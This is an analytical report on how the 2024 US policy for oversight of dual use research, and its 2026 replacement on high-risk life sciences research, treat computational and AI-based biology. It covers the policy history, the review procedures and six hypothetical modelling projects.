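# Whether the 2024 US policy on dual-use research covers computational and AI-based biology

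## What the 2024 policy required, and what became of it

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sets rules for reviewing federally funded research with dangerous pathogens and toxins. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued it on 6 May 2024 and gave agencies and research institutions a year to prepare. Most of the text concerns laboratory experiments, such as those that might make a virus spread more easily between people. But OSTP also acknowledged that biologists increasingly work in silico, using computer modelling, simulation or artificial intelligence (AI) without handling any biological material.

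The policy covered computational and AI-based biology only through voluntary guidance. It required review of two categories of research, and computational work fell outside both. In Section 6.2.2, OSTP encouraged institutions to oversee some of that work themselves.

How much this exclusion mattered depends on how the two categories work, who applies them and what a university could lose by ignoring them. It also depends on the date, because President Donald Trump ordered the policy revised or replaced on 5 May 2025, one day before it was to take effect, and a new policy replaced it on 20 July 2026.

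### Three older policies and some definitions

The 2024 policy merged three earlier documents. A 2012 policy covered federal agencies' oversight of dual use research, and a companion policy from 2014 covered the duties of institutions that receive federal money. The 2017 guidance, usually called the P3CO framework, set out how departments should review proposals that might create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens.

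The merger also broadened the policy's scope. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page of ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. OSTP extended coverage to every "select agent", meaning every pathogen or toxin whose possession the government already regulates as a severe threat. The select agent list alone had 68 entries by August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

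The categories use three defined terms. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A pathogen with pandemic potential (PPP) is likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in people and would likely cause moderate to severe disease or death. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is a PPP produced by experiments that increase a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, or undermine existing immunity, so that it may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security. Viruses that circulate in nature therefore cannot be PEPPs, though they can be PPPs.

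The policy defines "life sciences" broadly enough to include genomics and bioinformatics, so computational biology counts as life sciences research. But the criteria for the two categories exclude it.

### Category 1 and Category 2

Category 1 is the policy's version of DURC, and a project has to meet three criteria to fall within it.

First, the research must involve a listed agent. The list includes the select agents, all pathogens in Risk Group 4, the highest National Institutes of Health (NIH) hazard group, and most in Risk Group 3, with exceptions such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. An agent without a risk group is included if federal guidance recommends handling it at one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment.

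Second, the work must produce, or be reasonably anticipated to produce, one of nine experimental outcomes. Some make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for instance by raising its transmissibility or toxicity or extending the range of hosts it can infect. Others weaken defences against it, such as diagnostic tests, drugs and vaccines. Third, the institution or funding agency must judge the research to be DURC.

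Category 2 has three criteria and no list of agents. The first is that the research involves a pathogen with pandemic potential (PPP) or is reasonably anticipated to result in one, so an experiment can qualify even if it starts from a pathogen with no pandemic potential. The second is one of four outcomes or actions: greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans, better evasion of human immunity, or the making, use or transfer of an eradicated or extinct PPP or a known pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). The third is a judgement that the work can be expected to lead to the development, use or transfer of a PEPP, or of an extinct PPP, that may pose a significant threat. OSTP named the eradicated and extinct pathogens as the two forms of smallpox virus and the 1918 influenza virus. A project that fits both categories goes into Category 2.

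The companion document, the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), separates the two categories of research by their main danger. For Category 1, the main danger is that someone misuses the knowledge or products of the research. For Category 2, it is that an enhanced or extinct pathogen gets into the human population, by accident or on purpose.

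Both categories depend on which outcomes are "reasonably anticipated". OSTP defined these as outcomes that people with the relevant expertise would generally expect "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The experts need not be highly confident that an outcome will occur, but one they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely" does not count. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so two committees could disagree in good faith about the same experiment.

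*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop where participants made this complaint. The 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who met in Reno in October 2024 supported the policy's aims, but found its language ambiguous and worried that institutions would apply the same rules differently. The organisers had invited them through professional networks, so their views may not be typical of the profession, but they were the sort of people who would have had to run the system.

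Research falls into Category 1 only if it meets all three criteria. This matters for computational research because the DURC criterion alone could plausibly cover software, since it extends to information and technologies as well as organisms. OSTP acknowledged that some research might pose DURC risks without involving a listed agent or outcome. It encouraged investigators and institutions to watch for such work and take suitable precautions, but it did not require review.

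### How a project moved through review

At the proposal stage, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, compares the planned work with the first two criteria of each category, the agent and the expected outcome, and flags any likely match to the funding agency. The agency first reviews the proposal for scientific merit. If it is considering an award, it notifies the institution, and the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that the institution appoints or borrows, reviews the case.

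The IRE checks the investigator's assessment, applies the third criterion and decides whether the work belongs in Category 1, Category 2 or neither. It reports to the agency within 30 days of its review. The agency verifies the decision and can come to a different one.

If the project is in scope, the IRE and the investigator weigh its risks against its benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan, which also deals with how the team will communicate its results. The institution has 90 days from its determination to send the agency a copy of the plan. What follows depends on the category:

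- For Category 1, the funding agency decides whether the potential benefits justify the potential risks.
- For Category 2, the agency refers the proposal to its parent department, which for NIH is the Department of Health and Human Services. A multidisciplinary panel there reviews the assessment and the plan. Among other things, it must satisfy itself that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same scientific question. It then makes a recommendation to the agency.

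For both categories, the agency must approve the plan before the experiments begin. The investigator then sends progress reports, yearly for Category 1 and twice a year for Category 2, and the IRE reviews the plan again at least once a year. If a project enters either category after it has started, the investigator must stop that work, notify the agency and the institution, and refer it to the IRE.

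The policy depends heavily on the investigator's initial assessment. Agencies may query any proposal, but the policy makes investigators and institutions responsible for identifying research that is in scope. The Trump administration later made this a main objection. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) lists the policy among "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting".

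An IRE needs at least five members. It can be a committee created for the purpose, an existing biosafety committee with extra members, or an outside body, which may be commercial. Together, its members must have broad enough expertise to assess the range of life sciences research at the institution, including expertise in biosafety and biocontainment. They should also know about PPPs, PEPPs and dual use concerns, and understand how to assess and manage risk. Anyone who is involved in a project or has a direct financial interest in it must not take part in its review, except to provide information the IRE requests.

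The department-level panel for Category 2 needs expertise in a longer list of fields, including biosecurity, law enforcement, ethics and medical countermeasure development. Neither list includes computer science or machine learning, although departments may add other relevant fields to theirs. An institution that accepted OSTP's invitation to review in silico work would therefore have had to find that expertise on its own initiative.

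### Federal money as the lever

The 2024 policy would bind institutions through the terms and conditions of each grant and did not have the force of law. The Congressional Research Service contrasted it with the select agent programme, which rests on statute and regulations and carries legal penalties. An institution that failed to follow the policy risked the suspension, limitation or termination of its funding, and the loss of future federal funding for the project and for its other life sciences research. The loss of future funding is a much more serious threat to a large university, because other laboratories could lose their grants over one laboratory's lapse.

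The policy has less influence over research that receives less federal funding. Many universities that hold federal grants also do privately funded research. Under Section 5.4, an agency that has the authority should have institutions attest that they oversee their non-federally funded Category 1 and Category 2 research in the same way as their federally funded research, and report each year how many such studies they oversee. In its notice on carrying out the policy, NIH (2025) "strongly encouraged" institutions to oversee such research but did not require them to attest to it.

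Section 6.3 addresses institutions that receive no federal money for life sciences research. OSTP strongly encouraged those doing risky work to adopt procedures similar to the policy's, and promised to consider other approaches outside the policy. A privately financed company could therefore do a Category 2 experiment without review under the policy, though other laws, such as the select agent rules, might still apply. The source of funding made less difference for in silico research, because even federally funded projects were subject to encouragement rather than requirements.

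### Was the policy ever in force?

Preparations were already behind schedule in the spring of 2025. Two scientific societies and COGR, an association of research universities, complained that NIH had still not supplied the details it had promised in January, including what the required documents should contain. The executive order followed, and accounts of its effect on the policy differ.

Section 4(a) of Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), instructed the director of OSTP to "revise or replace" the 2024 policy within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. The order did not revoke the policy or postpone its effective date. Gillum and colleagues write that the president "rescinded" the policy, but a few paragraphs later they accurately describe the order as calling for the policy to be revised or replaced. The order also directed OSTP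 to issue guidance on suspending federal funding, at least until the new policy was complete, for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

NIH withdrew its own arrangements for carrying out the policy but did not change OSTP's document. On the day the policy was due to start, NIH's *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security* (2025) announced that the order superseded the policy's "implementation at NIH". The next day, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), notice NOT-OD-25-112, rescinded the agency's January notice and misleadingly called the 2024 text the "proposed" policy, though OSTP had issued it in final form a year earlier. A second notice, NOT-OD-25-127 of 18 June, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), does not mention the 2024 policy by name. It terminated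 NIH support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspended support for all other such research, and gave grant holders until 30 June to check their projects for more of it.

As of 9 May 2025, no other agency had told institutions how it would carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Left to decide for themselves, universities reached different conclusions. The University of Michigan's *New Federal Policy on Research with Pathogens and Biological Toxins* (2025) told researchers to keep following the "current" 2024 policy. A UC Santa Barbara newsletter, *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*, reported that the University of California had advised its campuses to apply the UC system's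 own version of the rules for any funder that had not rescinded its implementation of the policy. The University of Illinois' *White House Issues Executive Order* said that the order "pauses" the policy and that the older DURC policies and P3CO framework remain in place.

The primary documents best support the reading that the policy formally took effect on 6 May 2025 and remained in force until OSTP replaced it. But it never operated at NIH, and because the policy works through grant conditions, this mattered more to most laboratories than its formal status. The Illinois reading has less support because the order does not mention the older policies.

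The replacement arrived more than ten months late. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* gives 20 July 2026 as the date of OSTP's approval, and the policy document carries the same date. In Section 5 of the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), OSTP replaced the 2024 policy "including the oversight described in" the documents of 2012, 2014 and 2017. This wording replaces all four but leaves unclear which of them had applied in the meantime.

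The suspension of funding outlasted the old policy and continues until agencies have issued their implementation guidance, for which the new policy allows up to 180 days, and have set up the new review bodies. NIH told grant holders in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already on hold would stay on hold until it had set its own requirements.

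## How computational research came to be covered only by voluntary guidance

In January 2023, the government's advisers recommended leaving computational research out of review. In September 2023, OSTP asked the public whether some of it should face mandatory review. In May 2024, OSTP settled on voluntary guidance.

### The advisory board's recommendation

In February 2022 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, to evaluate the older dual use and P3CO policies. The board's tasks included reconsidering the definition of DURC in light of the life sciences' convergence with other disciplines.

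On most questions, NSABB wanted more oversight. The January 2023 draft of its *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* recommended extending DURC review from 15 listed agents to any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent. The board also wanted to delete "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC, because the phrase might keep reviewers from identifying some dangerous work.

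Under Recommendation 10.3, review of computational research ("bioinformatics, modeling, and other in silico experimental approaches") was "not recommended at this time". The same sentence applied this to research on genes taken from pathogens.

The board gave its reason in Finding 10. It accepted that in silico work could produce knowledge or technologies that someone might misuse, and noted that others had called this a potential gap in oversight. But in silico approaches usually need real-world experiments to validate them, and the board expected that "in many circumstances" those experiments would fall under its framework. In those cases, a dangerous design would be reviewed when someone tried to make it.

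This reasoning works best when the modellers and the experimenters belong to the same federally funded project. It is weaker when a team publishes a model, because its users may work for a private company or in another country, where the policy has little or no force. The exclusion also fits poorly with Finding 2, in which the board said that reviewers should identify enhanced pathogens based on what the research might produce and "not on the specific experimental approach or method". Computational research is defined by its method, though in Finding 2 the board was discussing work that creates or uses actual pathogens.

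The board did not mean the exclusion to be permanent. It called for continued assessment of the risks and benefits of in silico approaches, and said this assessment "must inform" future decisions about the policies' scope. It added in the executive summary that investigators and institutions "should be aware of the potential risks of such research". That sentence is the closest the draft comes to the voluntary approach OSTP later took.

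The board debated the draft on 27 January 2023. The minutes (NSABB, 2023) summarise the recommendation on in silico research but record no discussion of it by members or the nine public speakers. Much of the debate was about whether the board was going too far with laboratory research. Mark Denison, a board member from Vanderbilt University, said that commenters were anxious about overreach and that the proposed scope might be too broad. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it would slow or stop necessary work. Given these concerns, a proposal to have reviewers cover computational projects too would probably have met resistance, but the minutes do not show that anyone made one.

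Members voted unanimously to accept the report with modifications, on the understanding that these would not change the "spirit and intent" of the recommendations. The final version followed on 6 March. NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) confirms that the final version included changes from the January meeting.

It is less clear whether the final report kept the words "not recommended at this time". When OSTP cited the report that September, it listed the recommendation on in silico research under a new number, 10.2, and repeated only the call for continued assessment. The board may have cut the words, or OSTP may have left them out because it was about to ask whether they still applied. Since the board had agreed to keep the substance of its recommendations, the final report probably did not call for mandatory review.

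### OSTP asks about mandatory review

OSTP published OSTP's *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023) on 1 September 2023 and gave the public 45 days to answer. Question 6 dealt with in silico research, which the existing policies did not cover. OSTP first asked whether any subset of it should require risk assessment and review, and how to define that subset without hampering work that carries little risk. It then offered a definition of its own. Review would apply to experiments "reasonably anticipated" to do one or both of the following:

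- produce computer models that make it directly possible to design, by prediction, an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (the older name for a PEPP), or a novel pathogen or toxin covered by the revised policy, that someone could construct by genome editing or by synthesis from scratch;
- compile datasets that link genetic or protein sequences to pathogenic functions measured in experiments, in a manner "sufficient" for someone to build such models from them.

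The first trigger is fairly narrow. The model has to "directly" enable the design of something that the policy covers and that can be built. A tool that only improved general understanding of how viruses work would probably not have met this trigger.

The second trigger would have applied to a different group of scientists. A laboratory that measured how changes in a virus's sequence affect its behaviour could have come under review because of its data, even if it never built a model. Its committee would have had to judge what other people could do with those data. The answer could change, because a dataset too small to train a useful model one year might be large enough a few years later with better methods.

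OSTP called this "one possible way" to define the category and asked about the benefits and challenges of implementing it. OSTP had not yet committed to mandatory review.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supported OSTP's category in *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023). It singled out the part about models that could result in the design of enhanced pathogens or toxins, but did not comment on the datasets. It argued that biological design tools were improving quickly, citing a recent demonstration that a single neural network could model a wide array of biomolecular assemblies, and that large language models were opening the tools to a wider range of users.

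The Institute for Progress also went further than OSTP, which had asked about reviewing research. The institute wanted the policy to specify which computational tools should have limits on public access, and thought developers should reconsider releasing the most advanced biological design tools as open source. To keep up with the field, it proposed an NSABB study, or a workshop of experts from industry and academia that could meet again every year or so. Restricting access would limit who can take a finished model into a laboratory, which bears on the risk that the NSABB had left out of its reasoning.

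Other respondents concentrated on laboratory work, but some of their arguments bear on question 6. In Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (2023), a group of public health and security experts opposed tying DURC review to a list of agents. They argued that the danger to the public depends on what the research is expected to produce, whatever organism it starts from, and that an organism's name becomes a less reliable guide as biological engineering grows more powerful. The signatories, listed in the center's *Center for Health Security faculty respond to White House Office of Science* (2023), included Gerald Parker, the NSABB's chair, in his individual capacity.

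They made this argument about experiments, but it arguably applies more strongly to computational design, where there may be no starting organism. OSTP did not adopt the argument for Category 1, which kept a list, though a much longer one.

Stephanie Batalis's *RFI Response* (2023), written on behalf of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did not address question 6, but it contains evidence on how well anyone could apply a test based on anticipated outcomes. It drew on a CSET review of nearly 500 publications on experiments that add to or reduce an organism's functions. Nearly a third of those publications reported both kinds of result. Batalis concluded that the effects of a genetic change are hard to predict, and that risk assessments should not rely on predicted outcomes alone.

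Her finding can support either side on question 6. If experts struggle to predict what a mutation will do, a computer's design may well fail in the laboratory, and the NSABB had some reason to wait for the experiment. But a model that made such predictions reliably would also remove an obstacle for people who want to cause harm. OSTP aimed its first trigger at such models.

### What OSTP adopted in 2024

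In the policy it issued in May 2024, OSTP still singled out certain models but dropped the requirement to review them.

| | NSABB draft, January 2023 | OSTP request, September 2023 | Policy and guidance, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of in silico research | "Not recommended at this time" | Possibly mandatory for a defined subset | Encouraged "on a voluntary basis" |
| Models concerned | None singled out | Those that directly enable "predictive design" of an enhanced pathogen, or of a novel pathogen or toxin the policy covers | Those that "can directly enable the design" of a PEPP, or of a new agent or toxin |
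| Datasets | Not mentioned in the recommendation | A trigger for review in their own right | Something to share responsibly |

The encouragement is in Section 6.2.2 of the policy, and part J.2 of the Implementation Guidance explains how to act on it. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quote the central passage of J.2.

The passage addresses principal investigators and institutional review entities (IREs), who also handle the mandatory categories. It encourages them to "conduct similar assessments of the benefits and risks" of the research and to take risk mitigation measures "as appropriate". The obvious template is the review of Category 1 and Category 2 projects, which weighs benefits against risks and includes a mitigation plan. For a computational project, the part of the plan on communicating results may matter most, because the result is often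 a model that others can download and run.

The next words limit the research to "the development of potential dual-use computational models", so the passage is about building a model and does not mention using an existing one. As in 2023, the model must be able to enable design "directly". The design must be of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin.

The guidance then gives the example of tools designed to predict changes to a genetic or protein sequence that are expected to make a PEPP, or a novel or mutated PPP, more virulent, more transmissible or better at evading immunity once someone synthesises it. "Designed to" refers to the developer's purpose, so a general model built for another purpose does not match the example, even if it could make the same predictions. It could still meet the broader description in the guidance's preceding sentence.

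The 2024 text is broader than the 2023 proposal in two respects. In the proposal, OSTP limited its first trigger to novel pathogens and toxins "covered under a Revised Policy", and the 2024 text has no such limit. Section 6.2.2 also applies regardless of who funds the research, while the mandatory categories depend mainly on federal grants. OSTP could make the guidance this broad because it was voluntary. A university that ignored it did not risk losing funding, so its exact scope mattered less.

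Under the 2023 proposal, compiling certain datasets would have been enough to trigger a review, but in 2024 OSTP asked only that researchers share data responsibly. Experiments that generate such data can still fall within Category 1 or Category 2 if they meet the ordinary criteria, but they are then reviewed because of the experiment itself, not because of models that someone might later train on the results.

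Whatever its actual reasons, OSTP had good practical grounds for caution. A mandatory rule would have required committees with little or no computing expertise to decide what a model "directly" enables and when a dataset is "sufficient". Their institutions could have lost federal funding for noncompliance. The government soon asked the NSABB for help with the same problem, which suggests it did not consider the matter settled.

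### The working group on in silico research

Two NIH officials, Lawrence Tabak and Lyric Jorgenson, were scheduled to present a "Charge to the NSABB" at the virtual meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on 21 November 2024 (NSABB, 2024). Under the charge, which appears on the board's official NIH web page, the board was to develop strategies for identifying the risks of in silico research, computational models and datasets, and options for reducing those risks.

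The charge again treated datasets and models equally. It expressly included datasets that could be used to develop models for designing a PEPP or a novel agent or toxin, and in silico experiments that could themselves meet the definition of DURC. It also listed more properties of concern than the example in J.2, including survival in the environment and difficulty of detection or attribution.

Some of the measures that NIH asked the board to explore resemble what IREs already did, such as assessing risks and benefits against clear criteria and educating researchers. Others were specific to AI models and datasets:

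- evaluations that measure how able and how inclined an AI model is to assist with specific dual-use tasks in biology;
- safeguards on models that users reach through a company's servers, and "Know Your Customer" checks on who those users are;
- "structured access", in which a developer hosts a model or dataset and controls its use instead of releasing it outright;
- guidelines on the misuse of general-purpose AI models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency.

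Most of these measures apply after a developer has built a model. The 2024 guidance, like the policy as a whole, relied on review by the researcher's own institution, which has little control over a model once it is public.

NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (January 2025) lists twelve people. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University co-chaired the group. Its members included two computer scientists, Su-In Lee and T. M. Murali, the ethicist Alex John London, and Newton Wahome, who led AI work at the vaccine funder CEPI. Becky Mackelprang came from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which had submitted *Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2023) in response to OSTP's 2023 request. The group thus had computing expertise, which the policy did not require an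 IRE to have.

There is no sign that the working group ever reported. In September 2026 NIH still listed the group's charge under current activities, and the most recent report on the page was from March 2023. The board's charter requires the full board to deliberate on a working group's advice and bars the group from reporting directly to a federal official without statutory authority. The charter also provides for about three board meetings a year, but the board had not met since November 2024 and had shrunk to five voting members out of a possible 25. By September 2026, OSTP had also replaced the 2024 policy, whose "scope and goals" the working group's charge was written to follow.

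## Computational projects tested against the 2024 policy and its 2026 replacement

Without a report from the working group, an institution deciding whether a computational project needed review had to rely on the wording of the 2024 policy and its guidance. Under that wording, a computer model can meet the definition of DURC. But the criteria for Category 1 and Category 2 refer to research with agents and to experimental outcomes, and OSTP put in silico work in Section 6, "Research Outside of Policy Scope".

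### Could a model fall into a 2024 category?

There is a case for reading the categories broadly. OSTP did not define "involves", and a team that models a protein from Ebola virus, a listed agent, is arguably doing research that involves the virus. Some of the outcomes are also not clearly changes to a physical organism. The Implementation Guidance gives examples of the risks behind each Category 1 outcome. One is research that "develops a method for producing or disseminating large quantities" of a pathogen or toxin, and a method is a kind of knowledge. On this reading, Section 6.2.2 covers only the in silico work that fits neither category.

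The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), which summarises an April 2025 workshop of 250 participants, states in its overview that in silico research "also may fall under the DURC and PEPP research categories". This appears to support the broad reading, but the sentence is probably about the policy's definitions, because the overview explains the two terms by quoting those and not the criteria for Categories 1 and 2. (For PEPP it quotes the definition of a PPP, apparently by mistake.) In silico research can meet the definition of DURC, but that alone did not make review mandatory.

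The documents better support the narrow reading, that purely computational work falls in neither category. Under the guidance, investigators checking for Category 1 ask whether their research "directly involves" a listed agent, and if it does not, they need not notify their funder or their IRE. Nearly all of the guidance's examples of risky outcomes describe someone creating or altering a pathogen or toxin. A sequence in a computer file is also not a PEPP, because a PEPP is a type of pathogen.

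Section 6.2.2 is even stronger evidence, because it describes the most worrying computational work the policy mentions. If those models are outside the categories, less dangerous ones probably are too. In Section 6, the U.S. Government also encouraged institutions to extend their oversight to research in which other fields "converge with biology", but added that the policy's requirements would not apply to this additional oversight. A university could therefore review a modelling project as if it were Category 1, but it would not have broken the policy by declining to.

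### What OSTP wrote in 2026

The 2026 policy has no Category 1 or Category 2. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to a risk-based approach. This fairly describes the change to Category 1, but Category 2 never had a list.

The central term is now dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The U.S. Government defines it as work on a biological agent that pursues or produces one of seven outcomes, or carries a "substantial risk" of producing one, and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

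1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. generating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The government will not fund DGOF research. It may fund "potential DGOF" research, which "could potentially result" in one of the same outcomes, but only after a single independent third-party body, which serves all agencies, has reviewed the proposal to make sure that the work is not DGOF research. The investigator and the IRE must also submit a plan for preventing DGOF research, and the plan cannot authorize it. The distinction between the two classes depends on the meaning of "substantial risk", which OSTP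 did not define.

A separate ban covers all life sciences research conducted in a "country of concern", and research conducted outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern.

OSTP says the policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent produced through in silico research, if that work would be DGOF or potential DGOF research. Purely computational research is "not prohibited", even if it involves designing new kinds of biological agent, unless an entity of concern takes part.

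The rule about making designed agents may overlap with the definition of DGOF research, which does not depend on where a design came from. The rule may still be useful because most of the seven outcomes are changes to an existing agent, and someone might argue that a wholly new agent has not been enhanced. OSTP evidently rejected that argument, since a footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) as a way of making an agent more harmful.

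The 2026 policy has no counterpart to Section 6.2.2, so OSTP no longer encourages institutions to weigh the risks of dual-use models. It will instead convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. OSTP gave the group no power to review projects, and did not specify its members, a deadline for convening it or any duty to report. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates the group's role by describing a new oversight body that will "review the technology's use and development".

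### Does "not prohibited" also mean "not reviewed"?

A federally funded institution must still check purely computational projects against the policy's definitions, because it must evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and OSTP again counted bioinformatics as life sciences research. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to that decision in writing. The institution must then attest that the project has been evaluated correctly. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) refers to new review and reporting requirements "for all life sciences research". On its web page about the policy, the U.S. Government expects everyone involved to "review and attest" before funding or work proceeds.

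For most computational projects the check should be short, because the definitions of DGOF and potential DGOF research both begin with research "with a biological agent". However, the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year, and an institution that deliberately files a false one can lose its federal research funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

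It is harder to tell whether a computational project could count as potential DGOF research and so need independent review. The words "not prohibited" do not rule this out, because potential DGOF research is not prohibited either. Investigators must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones. OSTP also included an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading knowledge, among the possible consequences for society. A cautious institution might conclude that a model able to design immune-evading viruses counts as potential DGOF research.

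That conclusion probably goes too far. An information hazard matters only if it results from research that uses a biological agent and could lead to one of the seven outcomes. The policy's definition of an agent covers microorganisms, infectious material, toxins and harmful components of them, and is hard to read as including digital sequences. OSTP also contrasted purely computational work with the work to which "this policy applies". CITI Program, which provides compliance training to research institutions, likewise concludes that the requirements apply when someone plans to create or modify an agent in a covered category, or when an entity of concern is involved.

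The policy's further category for risky international research is a clearer route to review. It covers life sciences research that could reasonably threaten public health and security and is conducted in a country with inadequate oversight. The definition does not mention a biological agent. An agency can fund such research only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work. A modelling project based partly at a university in such a country could therefore need an assessment, even if no entity of concern took part.

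### Six hypothetical projects

The table applies the narrow reading of the 2024 categories and assumes both policies are fully in operation. "Immune escape" means changes that help a virus evade immunity people already have. Every project except the company's belongs to a US university with federal life sciences funding.

| Project | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Federally funded model that predicts immune escape, with no laboratory work | Outside both categories; voluntary review encouraged | Evaluation and written attestation; funding allowed |
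| 2. The same project, building its designs | Probably Category 1 or 2, depending on the virus | No funding if DGOF; independent review if potential DGOF |
| 3. Published dataset of mutation effects measured in a laboratory | Mandatory review if the experiments meet a category's criteria | Ban, independent review or neither, depending on the experiments |
| 4. General protein or genome model with no pathogen aim | Outside both categories; voluntary review only if it could directly enable a dangerous design | Evaluation, plus attestation if federally funded; funding allowed |
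| 5. Project 1 at a company with no federal funds | Voluntary review encouraged | No requirement and no specific encouragement |
| 6. Project 1 with a partner in a country of concern | Same as project 1 | No federal funding if part of the research takes place there |

#### Building the designs

Under both policies, a team is treated very differently once it moves from designing something with a model to building it. Under the 2024 policy, the treatment depended partly on the virus. In May 2024, OSTP no longer regarded SARS-CoV-2 as a pathogen with pandemic potential, because of vaccines and widespread immunity. But according to the U.S. Government, experiments expected to help the omicron lineage evade that immunity could still result in a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Building designs expected to have that effect would probably have been Category 2 research, which the government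 could fund after a department-level review.

Under the 2026 policy, a team that builds viruses because a model predicts they will evade immunity is arguably seeking one of the seven outcomes. If the consequences could be serious, the work is DGOF research and cannot receive federal money. The team may want to develop a better vaccine, and OSTP accepted in a footnote that this kind of benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. It did not explain whether a large enough benefit could take a project out of the DGOF class. Work that is only potential DGOF research can in principle go to the independent review body, but projects that NIH has already paused will stay paused for now.

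A more accurate model makes it more likely that the follow-up experiment is in scope. OSTP kept the 2024 threshold of a "non-trivial likelihood" in the 2026 policy, as the definition of "has the potential". If a model has a good record of predicting immune escape, a team can hardly claim that the escape the model predicts is highly unlikely.

The NSABB left computational work out because reviewers would often see the experiments needed to validate it. If the government refuses to fund those experiments, fewer federally funded teams will propose them. Reviewers may then never see the designs, while the models themselves remain eligible for funding.

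Building a design usually means ordering DNA, which another policy addresses. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules that require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of design tools. The rules would affect the team that builds its designs but not the one that only publishes a model.

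#### Datasets and general models

The dataset comes from laboratory work, so review under both policies starts with the experiments. The definitions in the 2026 policy require a serious consequence, and publication might create one, because an information hazard counts. To meet the definitions, the experiments would also have to use a biological agent and be capable of leading to one of the seven outcomes. Possible safeguards for potential DGOF research include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript.

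If a second team in the United States only compiles published measurements into a training set, neither policy requires special review, because the team handles no agent. The compiled dataset could be more useful for training a model than any of the original datasets.

A developer's intentions don't reliably indicate the risk of a general protein or genome model. Participants in the National Academies workshop compared such models to a 3D printer, which can make a gun although nobody designed it to do so. They warned that someone could repurpose a model built to predict protein function. Institutions could consider this risk under the 2024 guidance, because they could ask what a model would directly enable. Under the 2026 policy, the main question is whether anyone plans to make or modify an agent, so the general model and the immune-escape model get the same treatment.

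#### The company

OSTP's 2024 encouragement was not binding, but it applied "regardless of funding source", so it included the company. The 2026 policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight if they conduct research in its restricted classes, and failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. A domestic modelling project is probably not in any of those classes, so the 2026 encouragement probably doesn't apply to the company.

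If the company received even one federal life sciences grant, it would have to evaluate all its life sciences research, including privately funded models, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research once a year. The immune-escape model would probably still pass.

#### The partner abroad

The two policies differ most in how they treat foreign partners. In 2024, OSTP planned to identify countries where the government should not fund Category 1 or Category 2 research. This would not have affected a purely computational project. The 2026 ban covers all life sciences research involving an entity of concern, even if the research is harmless. The government could therefore fund an immune-escape model that a US university builds alone, but not a model of a harmless plant protein if a partner in a country of concern does part of the work.

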